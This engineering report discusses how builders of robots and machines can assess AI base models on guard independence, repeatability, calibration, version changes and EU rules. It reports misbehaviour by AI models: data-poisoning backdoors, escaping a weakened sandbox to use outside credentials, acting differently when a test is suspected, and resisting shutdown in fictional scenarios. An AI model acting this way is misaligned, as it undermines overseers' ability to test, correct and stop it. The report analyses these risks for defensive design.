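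Nuclear plants deal with a similar problem in three layers: an ordinary control system, a second system that steps in to keep the reactor within a safe range, and a shutdown system, which engineers hold to the highest standard. The middle layer keeps expensive shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same for cars, with an AI-based safety system that deals with most problems early and gently, so that the crude backup seldom has to act. They also suggest different backups for different conditions, such as radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras that slow the car on a highway. Sometimes it is easier to change the job, for example by giving a shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't need to recognise other vehicles.

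### What shared errors do to the failure rate

Suppose a model issues a harmful command once in 1,000 hours, and a guard stops 99% of harmful commands. The rate that remains is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 hours. But if the guard uses the same perception as the model, and shared errors make it miss half of the harmful commands, the rate is

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005,

or once in 2,000 hours. That is fifty times higher, although the model and the guard's rules are the same as before.

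Even a small share of common errors does a lot of damage. Say that a tenth of the harmful commands come from perception errors that the guard shares, so it misses all of those, and that it still stops 99% of the rest. Harmful commands then get through at a rate of

0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.01 = 0.000109,

or once in about 9,200 hours. A guard ten times better at catching the rest would stretch this only to about 9,900 hours. A base model with half as many of the shared perception errors would stretch it to about 17,000. Once a guard is good, most of the remaining risk lies in the errors it shares with the model, and the builder can reduce those only by choosing a model that perceives better or by giving the guard information of its own.

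The guard's independence therefore deserves as much attention as its rules. A builder can list everything the guard shares with the model, such as cameras, maps, computer, power supply and training data, and ask what happens if each one fails. A guard built on the same base model as the controller shares almost everything with it. But using different parts doesn't guarantee independence, just as writing programs separately doesn't. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure rates of a model and its guard to estimate how often both will fail. For example, they doubt that any training set included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened in the Cruise crash.

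### The same input, different commands

A model that always responds to the same input in the same way is much easier to test. One trial per scene is enough, because a second would give the same result. If a model fails in a scene one time in five, it has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of passing five trials in a row, and the testers may never learn of the problem. By the rule of three, they would need 300 trials of a scene without a failure to show that the failure rate there is below 1%.

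Large models are not fully repeatable, even with settings meant to make them so. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to zero wherever the models allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed on some runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order.

Rounding is one reason the same input can produce different outputs, because it can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A supplier's servers handle many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the servers are. When two possible words have almost equal scores,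 a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the output. A robot might move differently because other customers were using the model at the same moment. Builders can measure the effect cheaply by replaying one recorded input a few hundred times.

A mistake that a model makes every time in a given scene is also easier to handle, because testers can find it and then exclude that scene from the operating domain or write a guard for it.

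### Confidence during a task and after it

A machine that asks for help when it is likely to fail needs a model whose confidence matches how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A robot with this pattern would ask for help with easy tasks, such as picking up a cup, and carry on alone with hard tasks that it is about to get wrong.

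How well an agent's confidence predicts success also depends on when it is measured. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. At the end of a task, a successful run had a higher confidence than a failed one about 85% of the time, where 50% is chance. Halfway through, no measure tested did better than 60%, and even nine-tenths of the way through none reached 70%. One reason is that the agents kept changing their approach, so early confidence often referred to one they later dropped. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one such change.

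In one set of experiments, restarting a finished run that ended with low confidence worked better than interrupting a run partway. A rover's route planner can use this result because it can discard a route without consequence before anyone transmits it. But a robot that is halfway through carrying a pan of hot oil can't start again.

The 85% is far better than the Princeton result for the most accurate agent, which was close to chance. The tasks, the models and the way of asking all differed, so a builder can't assume either figure for a new machine. Model size isn't a guide either. In the study by Li and colleagues, the smallest model (27 billion parameters) averaged 0.86 over the three sets of questions, and the largest (a trillion parameters) averaged 0.80.

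Training might improve these signals, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work on training for calibrated confidence covered single answers, not success on a long task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found the same weakness in models that control robots directly, whose confidence did not match their success. They tried two lightweight remedies: averaging the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, and rescaling it separately for each dimension of the movement.

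### Versions that change

Evidence about a model applies only to the version tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the rest of a system. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, so behaviour can differ greatly between models with nearly the same name. This update was an improvement, but an update can also make behaviour worse, as Waymo's did around school buses.

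Frequent model updates limit what anyone can learn from a machine's record. If a supplier replaces its model every six weeks, a machine that runs day and night logs about 1,000 hours with each version. Even if it never fails in that time, the record only supports a claim that it fails fewer than three times per 1,000 hours. A failure-free fleet of 1,000 such machines could support a claim of fewer than three failures per million hours, but only when the supplier is about to replace that version.

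Stanford Law School recommends repeating the old tests and validating the machine again after each material change, and advises companies to cover update notices in their contracts. A notice helps only if it leaves enough time for testing. If a robot's full set of tests takes two months, its maker needs both versions to be available for more than two months. The maker also needs the exact version identifier, because a name such as "latest" can refer to different models on different days.

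Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time even when the model is unchanged, because the databases, software tools and data formats around it change. The same reasoning applies to a robot that gets a new gripper or has its camera moved.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train base models partly on text from the public internet, where anyone can post. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that the number needed was nearly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though the larger models had trained on over 20 times as much data. An attacker therefore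 doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data, so a bigger training set doesn't dilute the attack.

The planted behaviour was harmless, since the models just produced gibberish when they encountered the trigger. The researchers don't know whether the result holds for larger models or for more damaging behaviour, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Later training may also remove some backdoors. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker could take over a robot by planting 250 web pages.

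The result matters to builders mainly because ordinary tests can't rule out a backdoor. A million successful trials without the trigger give no information about what the machine will do when the trigger appears. Builders can ask suppliers where the training data came from and how they filtered it, but few could check the answer. They can do more to reduce the harm from a backdoor. A limit on speed or force works as well against a planted behaviour as against an accidental error, and a machine that reads less outside text is less likely to encounter a trigger.

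### Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

Alignment training is the part of a model's training meant to make it behave as its developers intend. It can cover only some of the situations a robot will meet, so builders have to know how far its effects extend to the rest.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that some kinds of training carry over well to new situations. They worked with older Claude models that had misbehaved in a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on that test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits.

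Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that one obvious method failed to generalize. But Lindsey was writing later and about the general pattern, so builders should not assume that good conduct in tested situations will extend to others without evidence that it does.

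Describing the final stage of training isn't enough to settle this. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values in new situations because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

Good behavior in text does not always carry over to movement. Claude models that behaved well in written scenarios sometimes brought a simulated toddler a knife. Training a base model to control a robot can change its behavior further. Builders therefore need to test the finished machine in their own physical scenarios, and they should keep some of those scenarios from the supplier. The audits in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that if a supplier trains on the test cases, a better score may be weak evidence of better behavior elsewhere.

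### When a model can recognise a test

All of this testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

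Suppose testers run 3,000 trials without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 0.1%. But if the model treated 96% of the trials as possible tests, only 120 trials show what it does when it has no such suspicion, and those support a bound of only

3 ÷ 120 = 2.5%.

This is a worst case, because a model may mention that it could be in a test and then act as it would have otherwise. Still, the score alone doesn't show whether a model has improved or just behaves better when it detects a test. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test, although Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

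More realistic tests help, such as ones that replay recordings from machines at work. It also helps to compare test results with logs from actual use, and to run the model in shadow mode, as the US Air Force did with its satellite guardrails. A network like the one that turned InnoCube doesn't have this problem, because it receives 39 numbers and cannot represent the idea of a test.

### A stop that bypasses the model

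A person's ability to stop a robot shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. A stop command given to the model works only if the model receives it, interprets it correctly and acts on it in time. A model that has misinterpreted its surroundings may also misinterpret the command, and a slow model may still be generating its previous answer. Kutasov and colleagues also describe experiments with fictional scenarios in which models acted to prevent people from shutting them down.

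A switch that cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes is enough to stop a robot arm bolted to a bench. A walking robot would fall over if it lost power, perhaps onto somebody, so to stop safely it needs a separate balancing controller that can lower it to the ground. The same controller could act when a guard detects a fault. The controller needs its own access to the motors, and the model must not be able to change the controller's settings, because the model could then loosen the limits meant to constrain it.

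### Open-weight and hosted models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so a company can run a copy on its own computers or inside the machine. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the machine reaches it over a network. The choice between them affects several of these properties.

| | Open-weight model run locally | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing a version | The owner can keep the same file indefinitely | The supplier decides, within the contract |
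| Inspection | The owner can examine probabilities and internal activity | The supplier shows only what it chooses to |
| Safeguards | The owner has to build them | The supplier can add filters and monitoring |
| Delay | Depends on the machine's own computer | Adds network time and can fail with the connection |
| Withdrawal | The owner's copy keeps working | The supplier can end access |

*Last Step Matters* used only open-weight models because some of its confidence measures need the probability of each word, which suppliers of closed models don't provide. The owner of an open-weight model can also build a monitor that reads the network's internal activity, like the watchdog on the Air Force satellite. But the weights don't reveal what the model was trained on, so the owner can't tell from them alone whether somebody poisoned the data.

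Hosting has advantages. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can correct it for every customer in a day, whereas the owners of local copies may never hear about it. But the builder hasn't tested the corrected model. A supplier can also offer a much larger model than a robot can carry. In the Stanford spacecraft study, GPT-5.6 Terra was far more accurate than the small models.

Hosted models respond too slowly for fast machines. If a response takes a fifth of a second, a robot hand moving at one metre per second travels 20 centimetres in the meantime. A satellite out of radio contact gets no response, so the engineers who used Gemma in orbit had to put it on board. Some suppliers also install closed models on a customer's computers, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, so the installed copy keeps running even if the supplier withdraws.

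A local, frozen model is usually the better choice for direct control, even if it is less capable, because the machine's builder can test the exact file that will run. For planning that somebody checks, a hosted model's greater ability will often matter more than a local model's stability. A machine can combine a hosted planner with a local controller that brings it to a safe stop when the connection fails.

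### One model in many machines

When many machines share a model, their failures can coincide, as they did when seven Waymo cars drove into the same construction area on one day. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each fail on average once in 1,000 days. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If every failure has the same cause, such as a road marking that the model misreads, all 1,000 robots could fail on one day and none for the next 999. The average is the same, but a repair crew that can handle the independent failures could not handle 1,000 at once.

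A shared base model could spread this pattern across companies. A hospital that buys robots from two makers, so that one maker's robots can replace the other's, gains little protection against model faults if both makers built on the same model. To find out, it would have to ask each maker which model its robots use.

A fleet with two models needs two sets of tests and two safety cases, and both models will fail in some of the same scenes. Staggering updates takes less work. If a company installs a new version on 1% of its 1,000 robots first, a fault that appears within days affects ten robots instead of the whole fleet. This doesn't help with a fault that appears only in a rare scene, such as the first heavy snowfall of the year, because every robot may have the update by then. For such faults, the company needs a way to stop or slow all its robots at once, and enough staff to deal with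 them afterwards.

### What EU law makes suppliers disclose

Builders depend on suppliers for much of this information. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Most open-source models are exempt.

The law goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act and took effect on 27 July 2026, applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a model as a component must agree in writing with the system's provider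 on the information and help it will give. This applies even to general-purpose models under an open-source licence, although it is unclear who would sign for a model that anyone can download.

The amendment also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

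Factory robots will mostly fall outside them, because the amendment moved machinery into a group of products that only a few of the act's articles cover. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the act's rules on matters such as human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting, but they don't have to reflect its rules on what suppliers must provide to builders. A robot maker may therefore have to negotiate for information that a medical device maker can demand by law.

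The Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. Several of its requirements bear directly on the choice of model:

| Requirement in the European Union's Machinery Regulation | What it means for a machine with a base model |
|---|---|
| With few exceptions, an emergency stop that works in every operating mode | The stop can't depend on the model |
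| No hazard if the network connection fails | A hosted model needs a local fallback |
| A log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload | The builder must know which version is running |
| No actions beyond the defined task and movement space, for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" | A guard has to enforce the limits |
| Correction possible at all times, for the same machines | Someone must be able to intervene after sale |

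The regulation also requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration, which Bainbridge found people do badly. "Self-evolving" seems to describe a machine that keeps learning after sale better than one with a frozen model, so makers of machines with frozen models may dispute whether the last two rows apply to them. Standards that would settle such details don't exist yet, but EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes that the essential safety requirements still apply in full.

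### How much each property matters

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. For machines, the requirements also depend on whether anyone has time to check the output and whether the machine has a safe fallback state. The confidence requirement does not rise with autonomy, because a warning is of little use to a machine that has no alternative.

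| Property of the base model | Planner that someone checks | Direct controller that can stop safely | Machine with no safe fallback state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few perception errors shared with the guard | Medium: reviewers can use separate data | High: the guard may approve the same mistake | Essential |
| Consistency between runs | Low: reviewers can reject a bad plan | High: it determines how much testing is needed | Essential |
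| Calibrated confidence | Medium: it shows which plans need closer review | High: the machine has to stop before it fails | Low, unless a backup controller can take over in time |
| Stable versions and early notice | Medium: the checks remain in place | High: each change calls for new tests | Essential |
| Resistance to poisoned data | Medium: a plausible bad plan may pass | High: only the guard limits the effect | Essential |
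| Good conduct in new situations | Medium: reviewers can notice a harmful plan | High: guards can't cover every kind of harm | Essential |
| Same behaviour in tests and in use | Medium: people check the real plans | High: most evidence comes from tests | Essential |
| Ability to run without a network | Low: a late plan costs only time | High for fast movements | Essential |
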